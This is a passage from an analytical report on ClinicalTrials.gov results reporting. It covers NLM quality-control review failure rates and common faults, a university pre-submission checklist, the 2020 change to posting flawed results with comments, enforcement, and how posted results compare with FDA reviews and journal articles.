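The share of results submissions that passed review the first time appears to have been lower a few years later. *Addressing the quality of submissions to ClinicalTrials.gov for registration and results posting* (Tetteh, Nuamah and Keyes, 2020) puts it at less than 25% for all results submissions. The Final Rule took effect between the 2015 sample and this article, and its wider scope and new requirements may have made first submissions harder to get right. NLM may also have applied its criteria more strictly. The two figures alone are not enough to tell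 these explanations apart.

A single major issue is enough for NLM to return a record, so a high failure rate does not mean that most of the data are wrong. Longer records have more chances to fail. If a record had 20 outcome tables and each had a 5% chance of containing a major fault, independently of the others, the record would fail 64% of the time.

### The most common faults

A second NLM reviewer sorted the major issues in 215 of the 2015 submissions into categories. There were 471 issues, an average of 2.2 per submission, in 37 categories. The five most common categories accounted for 60% of the issues, and the top 12 for 85%. The examples in this table are invented.

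| Major issue | Submissions affected (of 215) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid or inconsistent unit of measure | 86 (40%) | A count of seizures has the unit "participants" |
| Not enough information about a scale | 55 (26%) | A mean depression score of 14, with no range |
| Internal inconsistency | 52 (24%) | 90 people analysed in a group that only 80 people started |
| Written results or conclusions | 47 (22%) | "The drug was well tolerated" in a description field |
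| Unclear baseline or outcome measure | 44 (20%) | "Clinical response", with no definition |

Three of the five concern how the team labelled or explained a number that may itself be correct. These faults can still make a table unusable. One real record reported responses in 121%, 133% and 111% of participants, the same kind of fault as the painkiller percentages in the lumbrexin example.

Dobbins and colleagues counted each category only once per submission, so a record with ten wrong units counted the same as a record with one. The figure of 471 therefore understates the number of corrections sponsors had to make.

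The percentages probably describe faulty submissions, not all submissions, because the second reviewer seems to have looked mainly at records that had already failed. If a third of the 215 had passed, as in the full sample, the standard deviation of the number of issues per submission would have been at least 1.5, but it was 1.3. If the 215 were typical of the 240 failures, about 27% of all first submissions had a problem with units.

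This study is small for such a large database and covers only four weeks of submissions, from before the Final Rule. The 215 records were chosen because they were easy to obtain, not at random, so other faults may be more common elsewhere. NLM's later figure for mismatched units, 19% of faulty first submissions in the year from July 2020, is about half the 2015 figure. Sponsors may have improved, or NLM may have defined the category more narrowly.

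### Companies and universities

Companies' submissions had somewhat fewer kinds of major issues than those of other sponsors. In the 2015 subsample, the 101 industry submissions averaged 1.9 different major issues, and the 114 non-industry submissions averaged 2.5. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (t-test, p < 0.01). However, the subsample probably consisted of failed records, so these averages do not show how often each kind of sponsor failed review.

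Some companies have far more staff for this work. At an online meeting in April 2020, representatives of two universities and the drug company Merck described how they prepare records, and the National Library of Medicine published their slides. At the University of Rochester Medical Center, one person spent the equivalent of a tenth of a full-time job managing 546 records. Johns Hopkins had more than 1,800 records and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Merck's department had 12 employees and 18 contractors, including 13 medical writers, but it also handled data sharing and removed confidential information from documents.

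At Merck, a second medical writer checks every record against the trial's protocol and study report, using a checklist based partly on NIH's own. This check can catch a miscopied number, which NLM cannot do. The writers discuss major comments at weekly meetings and log them to spot trends. They also ask government staff difficult questions before filing. Merck said its specialist team makes records more likely to pass after one round, but its slides give no success rate.

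Staffing doesn't fully explain the problems, because industry submissions in the 2015 subsample still averaged nearly two kinds of major issue each. In its modernisation report for 2019–21, the National Library of Medicine mentions other difficulties for large companies, such as coordinating across the organisation, meeting conflicting requirements from registries in other countries, and reporting trials inherited through mergers. The people filing results for an inherited trial may never have worked on it.

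### Why sponsors make these mistakes

Most people use the PRS infrequently. By 2021 it had about 218,000 users in more than 28,000 organisational accounts. Most users were responsible for fewer than ten records, though a few managed more than 5,000. NLM describes a "steep learning curve" for infrequent users, who have to learn the software and how to format their data to meet the review criteria. An investigator who files results once every few years has little chance to learn from earlier comments.

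According to the same NLM report, universities also have frequent turnover among investigators and must train new support staff, some of whom have little scientific background. Carrie Dykes of Rochester said in her April 2020 presentation that investigators and study staff often leave without a formal handover. This is a particular problem for results, because if a reviewer asks whether a figure of 130 refers to people or events, someone has to go back to the data, and the person who understood the data may have left.

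Research teams also tend to plan and write for readers other than the registry's. According to Merck's slides, protocols are "not written for 'cut and paste'" into ClinicalTrials.gov. Baluguri and Anderson describe the same problem with registrations, where staff must restate a complex protocol in structured fields and may leave things out or introduce inconsistencies. For results, habits from journal writing probably contribute too. A journal article can define an outcome in its methods section, report it in a table and interpret it in the discussion. Someone used to that format may omit definitions from the results tables and add conclusions to them, which would help explain two of the five most common faults.

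In 2021, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which works in partnership with the FDA, interviewed 26 people who file or oversee records about their difficulties. It then ran a survey from December 2022 to February 2023, which 92 people completed. CTTI's *Improving Timely, Accurate, and Complete Registration and Reporting of Summary Results Information* (2024) reports that 34% of respondents said responsible parties lacked clear guidance on whether their results would be considered accurate or complete. NLM had published its detailed criteria years earlier, so either the criteria had not reached everyone or people found them hard to apply.

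Some problems start in the trial protocol. In the same survey, 51% of respondents said that protocols lacked well-specified, measurable outcomes that met the registry's requirements. If a protocol lists an outcome only as "quality of life", the person filing the results must work out which questionnaire, score and date the investigators meant. NLM can return an unclear record, but it cannot make the investigators decide these things before the trial starts.

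Incentives may matter too. NLM's report lists a perceived lack of rewards for filing good data and of penalties for not doing so. A quarter of CTTI's respondents named a lack of concern about the consequences of noncompliance as an obstacle to reporting results.

These are people's own accounts of what makes reporting difficult, and some concern late filing more than faulty filing. Neither NLM nor CTTI matched people's answers to the review comments on their records, so the share of failures caused by turnover or vague protocols is unknown. CTTI's sample was also self-selected. Fewer than half of the 191 people who started the survey finished it, and CTTI recruited partly through professional networks for trial reporting. People outside those networks may well have found the process harder.

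### The Johns Hopkins checklist

Johns Hopkins tested whether a check before filing could reduce the failure rate. Its ClinicalTrials.gov support staff began reviewing all studies before submission, and wrote a checklist to keep their reviews consistent and to train new colleagues. They based it on NLM's criteria and on major comments the university had already received. Tetteh and colleagues then compared submissions from before and after the checklist.

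| | Registrations before | Registrations after | Results before | Results after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records submitted | 107 | 104 | 44 | 22 |
| First-round success rate | 45% | 80% | 11% | 41% |
| Average days in review | 18.9 | 2.1 | 115.8 | 39.3 |
| Average review cycles | 1.74 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 1.64 |

Among results from trials that the reporting law definitely or probably covered, the share posted within 30 days rose from 3 of 30 to 8 of 17. Tetteh and colleagues found the improvements statistically significant.

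The success rates for results are based on very few records, with 5 of 44 passing before the checklist and 9 of 22 afterwards. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the true rate had not changed. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 51 percentage points. The registration figures make a real improvement more believable because they come from larger samples and also show an improvement.

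It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the checklist, because there was no comparison group, such as a similar university without one, and Johns Hopkins made other changes around the same time. *2097 Johns Hopkins School of Medicine ClinicalTrials.gov Program challenges and successes* (Keyes, Atri and Nuamah, 2018) describes a programme launched in June 2016 that included an updated university policy. Under the programme, the number of records with late results fell from 111 to 9. Staff who were filing more promptly, with more support and more practice, might have submitted better records even without a checklist.

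The starting success rate of 11% was also unusually low, less than half the maximum of 25% that Tetteh and colleagues give for all results. Some of the rise may therefore have been a return to a more normal level, but the rate afterwards was well above 25%.

The fall in review time is the weakest evidence for the checklist. Before the checklist, review time averaged 116 days, with a standard deviation of 129 days. Since no review can take less than zero days, a few very slow records must have pulled the average up. Review time also depends on how many other records are waiting at NLM. The number of review cycles is less affected by this queue, and it fell by about a quarter.

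Based on this study, checking records against NLM's known objections probably helps more of them pass, so many faults must be avoidable without changing the trial. But 13 of the 22 later results submissions still failed, even though trained staff had checked them against a list designed for the purpose. Tetteh and colleagues measured only whether NLM accepted the records, not whether the numbers in them became more accurate.

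CTTI's interviews offer some support for central checking. Of the 25 organisations represented, 20 used a central unit for most or all of their submissions, and interviewees said these units improved consistency and the success rate. They also said some units were understaffed and had to wait for investigators to answer questions. A university can therefore shift some review work from NLM to its own staff, but it has to pay for those staff.

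### Submitters' complaints and NLM's response

Between December 2019 and March 2020, the National Library of Medicine asked the public how to improve ClinicalTrials.gov and received 268 responses. About half came from researchers and people who submit data. *Public Comments Received in Response to Request for Information (RFI)* reproduces nearly all the responses.

A commenter from the University of Pennsylvania asked for faster reviews, more communication with reviewers, and more consistent review of outcome measures, which he called "highly contested". Another commenter found it very difficult to enter trials with unusual designs, such as crossover trials, in which each participant receives the treatments one after another. A third thought the results form was too rigid and suggested linking to a published article instead.

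The commenter complained that the PRS kept listing records as problem records even when they had only advisory comments, which are optional. University administrators who used the list to find noncompliant trials therefore had to sort through records that needed no action. The commenter asked NLM to remove these records from the list.

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) answered the comments as a group, mainly at the April 2020 meeting and in its report the following year. Becky Williams, then acting director of ClinicalTrials.gov, summarised the responses at the meeting (transcript in NLM, *ClinicalTrials.gov Modernization Public Meeting*, 2020).

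| Complaint or request | NLM's response |
|---|---|
| Reviews of outcome measures are inconsistent | NLM listed "additional streamlining" of the review as a theme of the comments, and its 2021 report gave priority to more examples of good records |
| Reviews are too slow | Williams said that NLM processed and reviewed results in less than 25 days |
| Submitters need more contact with reviewers | The 2021 priorities included exploring a dedicated help line, but also better automated support to reduce the need for individual help |
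| The form does not suit unusual trials | NLM recognised the need to support a variety of designs, and the 2021 priorities included example records for specific designs |
| A link to a publication should replace the results tables | Williams said that the consultation was not intended to change any legal or policy requirements |
| Optional comments keep records on the problem list | The 2021 priorities included more flexible tools for managing records, without mentioning this list |

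The responses address burden better than consistency. Example records could help a sponsor understand what NLM wants, and might indirectly encourage reviewers to ask for the same things, but they do not resolve cases where two reviewers read the same outcome differently. The advisory group that helped NLM set its priorities did not directly discuss the review staff's needs. It recommended that NLM keep limiting its review to apparent errors, deficiencies and inconsistencies, so it saw no reason to abandon form review or extend it to the science.

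NLM's procedures could also produce new comments in later rounds. In 2013 it assigned resubmitted records to reviewers at random, so a sponsor could correct everything the first reviewer had asked for and then have a second reviewer find something else. NLM would see this as catching a fault the first reviewer had missed, but to the sponsor the requirements would seem to have changed, and the record would need another cycle.

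### Do reviewers agree with one another?

No good public measure shows how often NLM's reviewers agree. Dobbins and colleagues tried to assess agreement in the 2015 subsample, but their abstract does not include a figure, and the two reviewers did not work independently. NLM's later quality scores measure whether a checker approves of a completed review, not whether another reviewer would have written the same comments.

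A better test would give the same records to two reviewers who could not see each other's work. The simple percentage of agreement would still be misleading, because reviewers can agree by chance. If each reviewer returned a random two-thirds of the records, about the failure rate in 2015, they would both return four-ninths and both pass one-ninth, so they would agree 56% of the time by chance alone.

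Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two reviewers agreed on 80% of records, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. That is much better than chance, but one record in five would still pass or fail depending on who reviewed it. Two reviewers could also return the same record for different reasons, so a full test would have to compare their comments as well as their decisions.

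## Why did filed results go unposted, and are they still held back?

Until January 2020, NLM kept a trial's results off the public site until its reviewers had no major comments left. Most submissions fail their first review, so the public could wait months for results that a sponsor had filed on time. NLM now posts many results within 30 days, even if they still have problems. It holds back the rest until the responsible party has dealt with every major comment.

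### How failed reviews delayed results

Under the old procedure, NLM posted results as a whole, so a missing unit in one outcome table also kept the tables of deaths and other harms from the public.

Each failed review delayed posting by the time needed for a correction and another review. If every review takes 30 days and every correction takes 25, the most that the Final Rule allows, a record that passes the first time appears after 30 days. One that needs two reviews appears after 85 days, and one that needs three appears after 140.

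Results that Johns Hopkins submitted in 2017 and 2018 spent an average of 116 days in review before the university introduced its checklist and 39 days afterwards, or about 52 days per review cycle before and 24 after. The checklist may explain why records needed fewer cycles, but it doesn't obviously explain why each cycle took less than half as long. Either the university's staff were making corrections faster or NLM's queue was getting shorter.

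Few national figures are available. In 2012, fewer than half of NLM's reviews of results led to posting. NLM had cleared its backlog by October 2019, according to *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures*, but did not disclose how many records had been waiting or for how long.

### The "Results Submitted" label

While a record was under review, its results tab on the public site was labeled "Results Submitted". According to *About the Results Database*, this label means either that the results are waiting for NLM's review or that the sponsor or investigator is still working on NLM's comments. A trial with no results on file is labeled "No Results Posted".

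The "Results Submitted" tab listed the date of each submission and the date NLM returned it. A reader could therefore work out who was responsible for the current delay, because NLM had the record if the last entry was a submission and the sponsor had it if the last entry was a return. But the reader could not see any of the results.

The label also helps outsiders tell which sponsors have filed results. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* describes a website where University of Oxford researchers list trials with overdue results. Their software checks each trial's record for submitted results, including those that NLM has not fully posted.

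A sponsor can also cancel a submission before it passes review. The Oxford website then lists the trial as "Overdue (cancelled results)" until the sponsor files again. Without this category, a sponsor could file once, withdraw the results and still appear to have reported them.

"No Results Posted" is less informative. It can mean that the sponsor has missed its deadline, but it also covers trials that are still under way, trials the law doesn't cover, and trials with permission to report later.

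### The 30-day deadline and the 2020 procedure

The reporting law gives NIH 30 days after submission to make an applicable clinical trial's results public. Congress set that deadline long before NLM changed its procedure, but NLM held back results that failed review, often for much longer than the law allowed.

HHS faced this conflict when it wrote the Final Rule, which is now part of the Code of Federal Regulations. In its introduction to the rule, HHS described objections from people who had commented on the draft. Some wanted NLM to post results only after finishing its review, because errors could misinform readers. Some thought this harm would outweigh the benefit of faster posting. Commenters also suggested that NLM could compromise by posting only the sections that had passed review.

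HHS replied that it understood these concerns but that the law set a clear time limit between submission and posting. It promised that any record posted before its review was finished would carry a notice saying so. HHS based its decision on the wording of the law and did not argue that early posting was better for readers.

Section 11.52 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the NIH director to post results within 30 calendar days of submission, except for results that sponsors file voluntarily. The rule took effect in January 2017, but NLM did not start posting unfinished records until 1 January 2020, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov* (Elliott, Fine and colleagues, 2020), an article in NLM's technical bulletin.

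NLM knew about the requirement during those three years. Its slides from June 2017, which the university association COGR has on its website, list posting within 30 days "even if does not meet QC criteria" among the new requirements. But NLM first needed enough reviewers and a shorter queue, because its staff must finish their first review within 30 days to post a record with comments on time.

NLM now posts a covered record after each review. If the record still has major comments, readers can open it from the "Results Submitted" tab. It has a notice at the top that the review is unfinished and short standard comments on the entries with apparent problems. In its sample notice, NLM states that the sponsor or investigator is responsible for making sure the results meet the review criteria.

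After the responsible party addresses all the major comments, NLM posts a clean version without the notice. The earlier versions and the comments remain in a public archive. Elliott and colleagues also describe a new search field that lets users find trials with submitted results and check whether versions with comments are available.

In the invented trial of the back pain drug lumbrexin, readers would have seen nothing under the old procedure until the company had fixed all four faults. Under the new one, they could see the company's report that 130 percent of participants took extra painkillers, with a comment that the figure appears to be wrong, and its sentence that lumbrexin improved sleep more than ibuprofen, also with a comment. If the company passed on its second attempt, and it and the reviewers took all the time allowed, the faulty version would appear on day 30 and the corrected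 one on day 85.

### Which results does NLM still hold back?

NLM still holds back results that fail its quality control review unless the trial meets three conditions. It must be an applicable clinical trial, it must have started on or after 18 January 2017, and the responsible party must have first filed its results after the new procedure began.

| Results still subject to the old procedure | Condition they do not meet | First-time submissions a year, by NIH's 2026 estimate |
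|---|---|---|
| Voluntary submissions | The law does not require the results | 2,100 |
| Trials that must report only under NIH's own policy | The trial is not an applicable clinical trial | 1,200 |
| Covered trials that started before 18 January 2017 | The trial started too early | Unknown, but probably falling |
| Results first filed before January 2020 | The responsible party filed too early | None, but some old records may still be unfinished |

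The first two groups make up about 31% of the 10,760 first-time submissions that NIH expects each year. The true share may be higher, because NIH probably overestimates how many regulated trials file results.

HHS said in 2016 that it intended to post voluntarily submitted results as soon as practicable after the responsible party had corrected or addressed the problems. This sets no fixed deadline for posting, and if a sponsor never responds, its results could stay off the site indefinitely, even though the 25-day correction duty also applies to many voluntary submissions.

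The condition on start dates is harder to explain. Section 11.52 does not mention when a trial started, and NLM gave no reason in its October 2019 presentation. One possible reason is that it is hard to tell which older trials the law covers. The Final Rule introduced clearer criteria, but the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science notes that less of the information needed to apply them is available for trials that began before the rule took effect. NLM may have wanted to avoid mistakenly posting unfinished records that the law did not require it to post.

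A year after NLM changed its procedure, this condition still excluded most of the trials that should have reported results. In January 2021, 62% of the covered trials with results due had started before 18 January 2017, according to DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*. This share has presumably fallen as older trials have finished and reported.

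### How many filed results remain unposted?

In *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the department's agencies, checked whether NIH meets the 30-day deadline for posting results. The audit covered all 72 NIH-funded trials that had to report results in 2019 or 2020. Responsible parties had filed results for 47 of them, 35 on time and 12 late. NIH posted all 47 within 30 days, taking 14 days on average.

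This is surprisingly fast, because if fewer than a quarter of results submissions pass their first review, all 47 records are very unlikely to have passed within 30 days. NLM may have posted many of them with comments, but it could not have done so with any it received in 2019. The auditors may also have counted from the last submission instead of the first, since they did not specify which date they used. The audit is therefore good evidence that NIH was not holding back results from these trials, but it does not show how many of the posted records were free of major comments.

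Responsible parties had not filed results for the other 25 trials, so NIH had nothing to post. By February 2022, they had filed results for 14 of these trials and withdrawn one that had recruited no participants.

DeVito and Goldacre studied a much larger group, the 8,863 covered trials with results due when they downloaded the database on 18 January 2021. Responsible parties had filed results for 6,099 of these trials, but only 5,449 had full results on the site, meaning they had completed NLM's review. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

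| Status in January 2021 | Trials | Share of trials due |
|---|---|---|
| Results filed and review complete | 5,449 | 61% |
| Results filed but review unfinished | 650 | 7% |
| No results filed | 2,764 | 31% |

DeVito and Goldacre also mention 3,414 due trials that "had not submitted results", which appears to be a wording mistake. The figure equals the 8,863 due trials minus the 5,449 fully posted ones, so it must include the 650 trials whose results NLM had received. Using 3,414 as the number of trials with no results on file would overstate the true count by about 24%.

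NLM had probably posted some of the 650 with comments under the new procedure. It was still holding back others because they came from older trials. DeVito and Goldacre do not break the 650 down by start date, so the number that readers could see is unknown.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how long the process took. Results from these trials became due from January 2018, so the 6,099 submissions arrived over about three years, or roughly 39 a week. At that rate, the 650 unfinished records equal about 17 weeks of submissions, so the average record would have taken about 17 weeks to pass, assuming submissions arrived steadily and every record eventually passed.

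The true average was probably shorter, because submissions were likely increasing and some of the 650 may have been old records that sponsors had abandoned. But the estimate suggests that the full process could still take months even after NLM had cleared its backlog. Faster reviews don't reduce the number of corrections sponsors need to make or the time they take to make them.

No one appears to have published a count of unfinished records for 2026, or how long records stay on the site with comments. If the sponsor and the reviewers each used all the time allowed, a record would carry comments for 55 days after one failed review and 110 days after two. It could be much longer if sponsors miss their 25-day deadline.

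The FDA's figure of 29.6%, announced in April 2026, covers only trials with no results on file, so it does not fill this gap. It is close to the 31% in DeVito and Goldacre's data, which suggests that non-filing remains common, although the FDA may have counted a different set of trials.

### What happens if a sponsor ignores the comments?

If a sponsor does not answer NLM's comments on a newer covered trial, the results stay public with the notice and comments attached. If the sponsor does not answer comments on results that NLM is holding back, those results stay hidden. NLM cannot fine the sponsor in either case, but the FDA can take further action on trials that the law covers.

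The FDA first sends a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance. It then reviews the record again to decide whether there is a violation before it sends a formal notice or seeks a fine, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov*, the FDA's web page on notices and penalties. The FDA also publishes its pre-notices, a spokesperson said in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, so a sponsor may face public embarrassment before the agency makes a formal finding.

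The Bennett Institute's website uses a maximum fine of $11,569 a day, which starts after a 30-day notice period. At that rate, a sponsor that filed its results 100 days after receiving a notice could owe about $810,000. The legal maximum has since risen with inflation. The website does not calculate any additional fine after a sponsor cancels its results, because it is unclear how the law would apply.

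In practice, the FDA rarely goes this far. In a law firm's blog post, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) report that the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. That is about 18 pre-notices a year, and one formal notice for every 29 of them. They note that such notices can lead to fines, but do not report any that the agency has imposed. Some sponsors probably filed their results after a pre-notice and so didn't need a formal one, but these totals do not show how many.

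The first two formal notices went to the drug companies Acceleron and Accuitis in 2021. Acceleron had not filed results for a trial in kidney cancer, and Accuitis had not filed them for a trial in rosacea, a skin condition. Neither case shows how the FDA would treat a company that had filed on time but left NLM's comments unanswered.

The FDA's reminders of 30 March 2026 concerned more than 3,000 trials, about 13 times the number of pre-notices in the previous 13 years. The FDA described them as an extra step that gave sponsors a chance to comply before it considered regulatory action. It did not say how many recipients had filed nothing and how many had filed results but not finished review, so we can't assume that all 3,000 trials had missing results.

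People also disagree about why results are missing. In the FDA's announcement, Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold accept that this may happen in a few cases, but in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Their firm advises companies on FDA rules, so they may see a more favourable side of the industry. Neither side provides data on sponsors' motives.

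For publicly funded trials, NIH can also withhold grant money. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH seldom did so. Of the 37 responsible parties in the audit that had filed late or not at all, 21 began a new NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results. An NIH official told the auditors that the agency avoided restricting funds because this would stop funding for the entire institution. NIH preferred to work with university staff to get the results filed.

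NIH was more successful with its own scientists. In January 2022 it adopted a policy under which those who did not report results could lose their jobs or approval for future trials. NIH told the auditors that all of its scientists who had to submit results had since done so. This is NIH's own account, from the first months of the policy, but it suggests that credible penalties can help.

NLM used to be able to withhold results from publication until the sponsor corrected them. Under the new procedure it has given up that leverage for newer covered trials, which makes enforcement more important. If a sponsor is content to leave flawed results on the site, only the FDA or a funder can put real pressure on it to correct them.

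### Is it better to hold flawed results or post them?

The main argument for holding back results is that readers could rely on flawed ones. A doctor might use a pain score without realising that the scale is missing. A researcher might copy a figure into a review of several trials without including NLM's comment. The risk is common because most results fail their first review.

However, holding results protects readers only from errors that reviewers can detect, and NLM can warn readers about those with a comment. A doctor who reads that a scale is missing knows not to rely on the score. The more dangerous errors are often plausible but wrong numbers. Reviewers would probably miss these, so NLM would post them under either procedure.

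Delay is also harmful because it withholds the sound parts of the record along with the faulty ones. If the lumbrexin trial had found serious liver damage, the old procedure would have kept that finding off the site while the company corrected the units for painkiller use. Patients might have enrolled in similar trials or taken the drug in the meantime.

The commenters' compromise, in which NLM would post only the sections that had passed, would avoid some of this delay. But it would be hard to apply when two sections contradict each other, as lumbrexin's enrolment and baseline figures did, because the reviewer does not know which section is wrong. A sponsor could also delay the posting of its most important outcome by leaving an error in the table that reports it. Posting everything with comments is simpler and gives the sponsor less control over what the public sees.

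The effect on sponsors' incentives is less clear. Under the old procedure, a company that wanted its results public had good reason to correct them quickly, but one with disappointing results had reason to delay. It could file a poor record on time, respond slowly and keep the results off the site while the public label showed that it had submitted them. There is no evidence of how often this happened, if at all.

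Early posting removes most of the benefit of stalling. It also gives sponsors a reason to file a good record the first time, since anyone can find the faulty versions in the archive. But a sponsor that mainly wants to post its data may see less need to finish the review. Nobody appears to have measured whether sponsors have corrected their records faster or slower since January 2020. Researchers could study this using the public record, which lists the dates when sponsors submitted results and when NLM returned them.

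For trials that the law covers, early posting seems the better policy, because readers get the results sooner and comments can warn them about most of the errors that a longer review would have caught. The answer is less obvious for voluntary submissions, because some sponsors might not file at all if NLM were going to publish their mistakes. But that risk does not justify holding results forever when a sponsor has stopped responding. NLM could give voluntary submitters a fixed period to correct their mistakes in private, then post the results with comments.

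## Are results that pass review accurate?

A results record can be accurate in that its numbers agree with one another, with other accounts of the trial, or with the data the investigators collected. NLM's review directly checks only whether the numbers agree with one another, so a record can pass and still be wrong.

Suppose the lumbrexin company had swapped its two pain scores, making ibuprofen look like the better drug. Both scores would be plausible and the participant numbers would still add up, so the reviewer would have no reason to comment. If a journal article gave the scores correctly, a reader could see that the registry and the article disagreed, but only someone with the participants' own pain ratings could tell which was right. Vuković and Pranić (2025), in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, found a real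 case like this among 258 trials, where the results of two groups were swapped between the registry and the article.

Outsiders rarely have the participants' data. Most research on accuracy therefore compares posted results with FDA documents or journal articles.

### Comparison with FDA reviews

The best evidence comes from *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016), which compared posted results with the medical and statistical reviews that the FDA publishes for the drugs it approves. NLM funded the study, and two of the five authors worked there.

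In the interview *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@fda.gov Report Complementary Information*, Woloshin explained why the researchers considered FDA reviews a better check than journal articles. FDA staff can redo the analysis because they have data on individual participants, which journal editors and peer reviewers do not have. The FDA also sees trials and outcomes that a company may never publish.

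The sample was 100 randomised trials that 24 companies had run to win approvals for 32 drugs, granted between January 2013 and July 2014. All 100 trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov in March 2015, when NLM was still posting only results that had passed its review.

| Posted results | Comparable information in FDA reviews | Results that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 137 primary outcomes | 134 outcomes | 107 outcomes |
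| 96 trials with serious adverse events in either source | 14 trials | 7 trials |
| 62 trials with deaths in either source | 25 trials | 8 trials |

The sources agreed on the results of 78% of the primary outcomes, and most of the differences were smaller than 10%. For example, a fall of 3.1 points in one source and 3.0 in the other would differ by about 3%. Schwartz and colleagues could not validate the primary results of 14 trials, so some of the remaining 22% may be unchecked rather than wrong.

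The figures for harms are worse, but the evidence for them is much weaker. FDA reviewers often added up adverse events across several trials, so their totals couldn't be compared with a single trial's record. With only 14 comparable trials, the true rate of disagreement on serious adverse events could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%. The FDA reviews also contained results for only 19% of the 1,927 secondary outcomes.

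These trials probably give a favourable picture of the database. The companies knew that the FDA could reanalyse their data, which is not true of most university trials. The agreement also can't be credited to NLM, because a company would often take the figures for both agencies from the same analysis. A mistake in collecting the data could therefore appear in both sources.

Woloshin also pointed out that perfectly accurate numbers would still leave questions about a trial's design, such as the dose of the comparison drug. That dose was the flaw in the lumbrexin trial.

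### Comparison with journal articles

Researchers have often compared posted results with journal articles, and regularly find differences. Hartung, Zarin and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications*, drew a random sample of later-stage trials and matched 110 of them with articles. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined 94 phase 3 trials that leading journals published in 2016 and early 2017. Companies funded 95% of those trials, whereas 79% of the anaesthesia trials had no industry funding.

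| Comparison | Trials | Main results differ | Serious adverse events differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartung and colleagues | 110 | 20% | 35% |
| Talebi and colleagues | 94 | 21% | 26%, and another 30% not comparable |
| Vuković and Pranić | 258 | 33%, including some not comparable | 62% |

The rates are hard to compare because each team defined a discrepancy differently. Talebi and colleagues found at least one discrepancy in 74% of trials, but that includes small differences in average age and cases where the two sources only used different formats, such as a mean age in one and age bands in the other. The 21% for primary outcomes is more useful because in 19 of those 20 trials, the two sources gave different results for the same outcome.

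Most differences probably would not change a reader's view of the treatment. *Reporting of Results in ClinicalTrials.gov and High-Impact Journals* (Becker, 2015) describes an earlier project that also compared registry results with articles in leading journals. According to RAPS (2014), only six of its 96 trials had differences large enough to alter the interpretation. The registry and the journals differed far more in which outcomes they reported. Of 2,089 secondary outcomes, 20% appeared only in the registry, 50% only in the journals, and 16% in both with the same results.

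For those six trials, the researchers could not tell which source was right. A mismatch may come from a typing mistake in either source, and sometimes neither is wrong. Suppose six of the 100 people in the lumbrexin group had dropped out. The company might report a mean fall of 3.1 points on ClinicalTrials.gov for all 100, using an estimate for those six. Its article might report a fall of 3.3 points for the 94 who finished. Both figures could be correct, but a reader would need to know why they differ.

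Talebi and colleagues suggest other innocent explanations. A team may publish before collecting all the observations, or refine its analysis later and forget to update the registry. Vuković and Pranić add that different people may prepare the record and the article. They also consider deliberate changes possible, but readers cannot determine anyone's motive by comparing the two documents.

Comparisons with published articles leave out a large part of the database, because many posted results have no article. In *Evaluation of the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, Zarin, Tse and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sets of posted results from studies completed in 2014 and found no article reporting the results of 57. Talebi and colleagues think their estimate is conservative, because teams that both file results and publish in leading journals are likely to follow good reporting practices.

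### Are harms more complete in the registry?

Registry records have generally reported serious adverse events more completely than journal articles have. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* covers a random sample of 600 drug trials with posted results, half of which had no published results. For trials with both posted and published results, the registry was significantly more complete, and it almost always included serious adverse events. In Hartung and colleagues' sample, the number of people with serious adverse events differed between the two sources for 38 trials, and the registry had the higher number in 33 of them.

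Even for small studies, articles can omit serious adverse events that the registry includes. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. Among 46 studies with both posted results and articles, five serious adverse events, each from a different study, were in the registry but not in any of the articles.

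The likely reason is that the registry's form gives sponsors less choice. They must list every serious event, and other events above the 5% threshold, while authors and journals can set their own rules for what to include. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) examines these selection rules, which can produce inconsistent accounts of a single trial. If the lumbrexin article listed only events that affected at least 10% of participants, it would leave out headaches that affected 7%, but the registry would include them.

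The newest comparisons are less favourable to the registry. In the anaesthesia trials, 33 articles included a category of serious event missing from the registry, and 20 registry records included an event description missing from the article. The 62% rate of disagreement includes 84 trials, out of 258, where the registry listed zero serious events and the article did not mention serious events at all. If these were not counted as disagreements, the rate would be about 30%. The registry is still more helpful in such cases, because a reader of the article can't tell whether there were no serious events or the article omitted them.

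*Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026) found serious events reported in 31 of 45 registry records and 26 of the 45 matching articles. The gap is small, and the figure for articles is uncertain because the two researchers who independently judged whether articles reported serious events agreed hardly more than they would have by chance (kappa 0.17). They settled their differences by discussion.

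The registry has been less reliable on deaths than on other results. In the transfusion trials, 27 articles reported on deaths but only 20 registry records did. According to The Hospitalist's account of Hartung and colleagues' study, articles reported deaths in 17% of the trials that had none in the registry.

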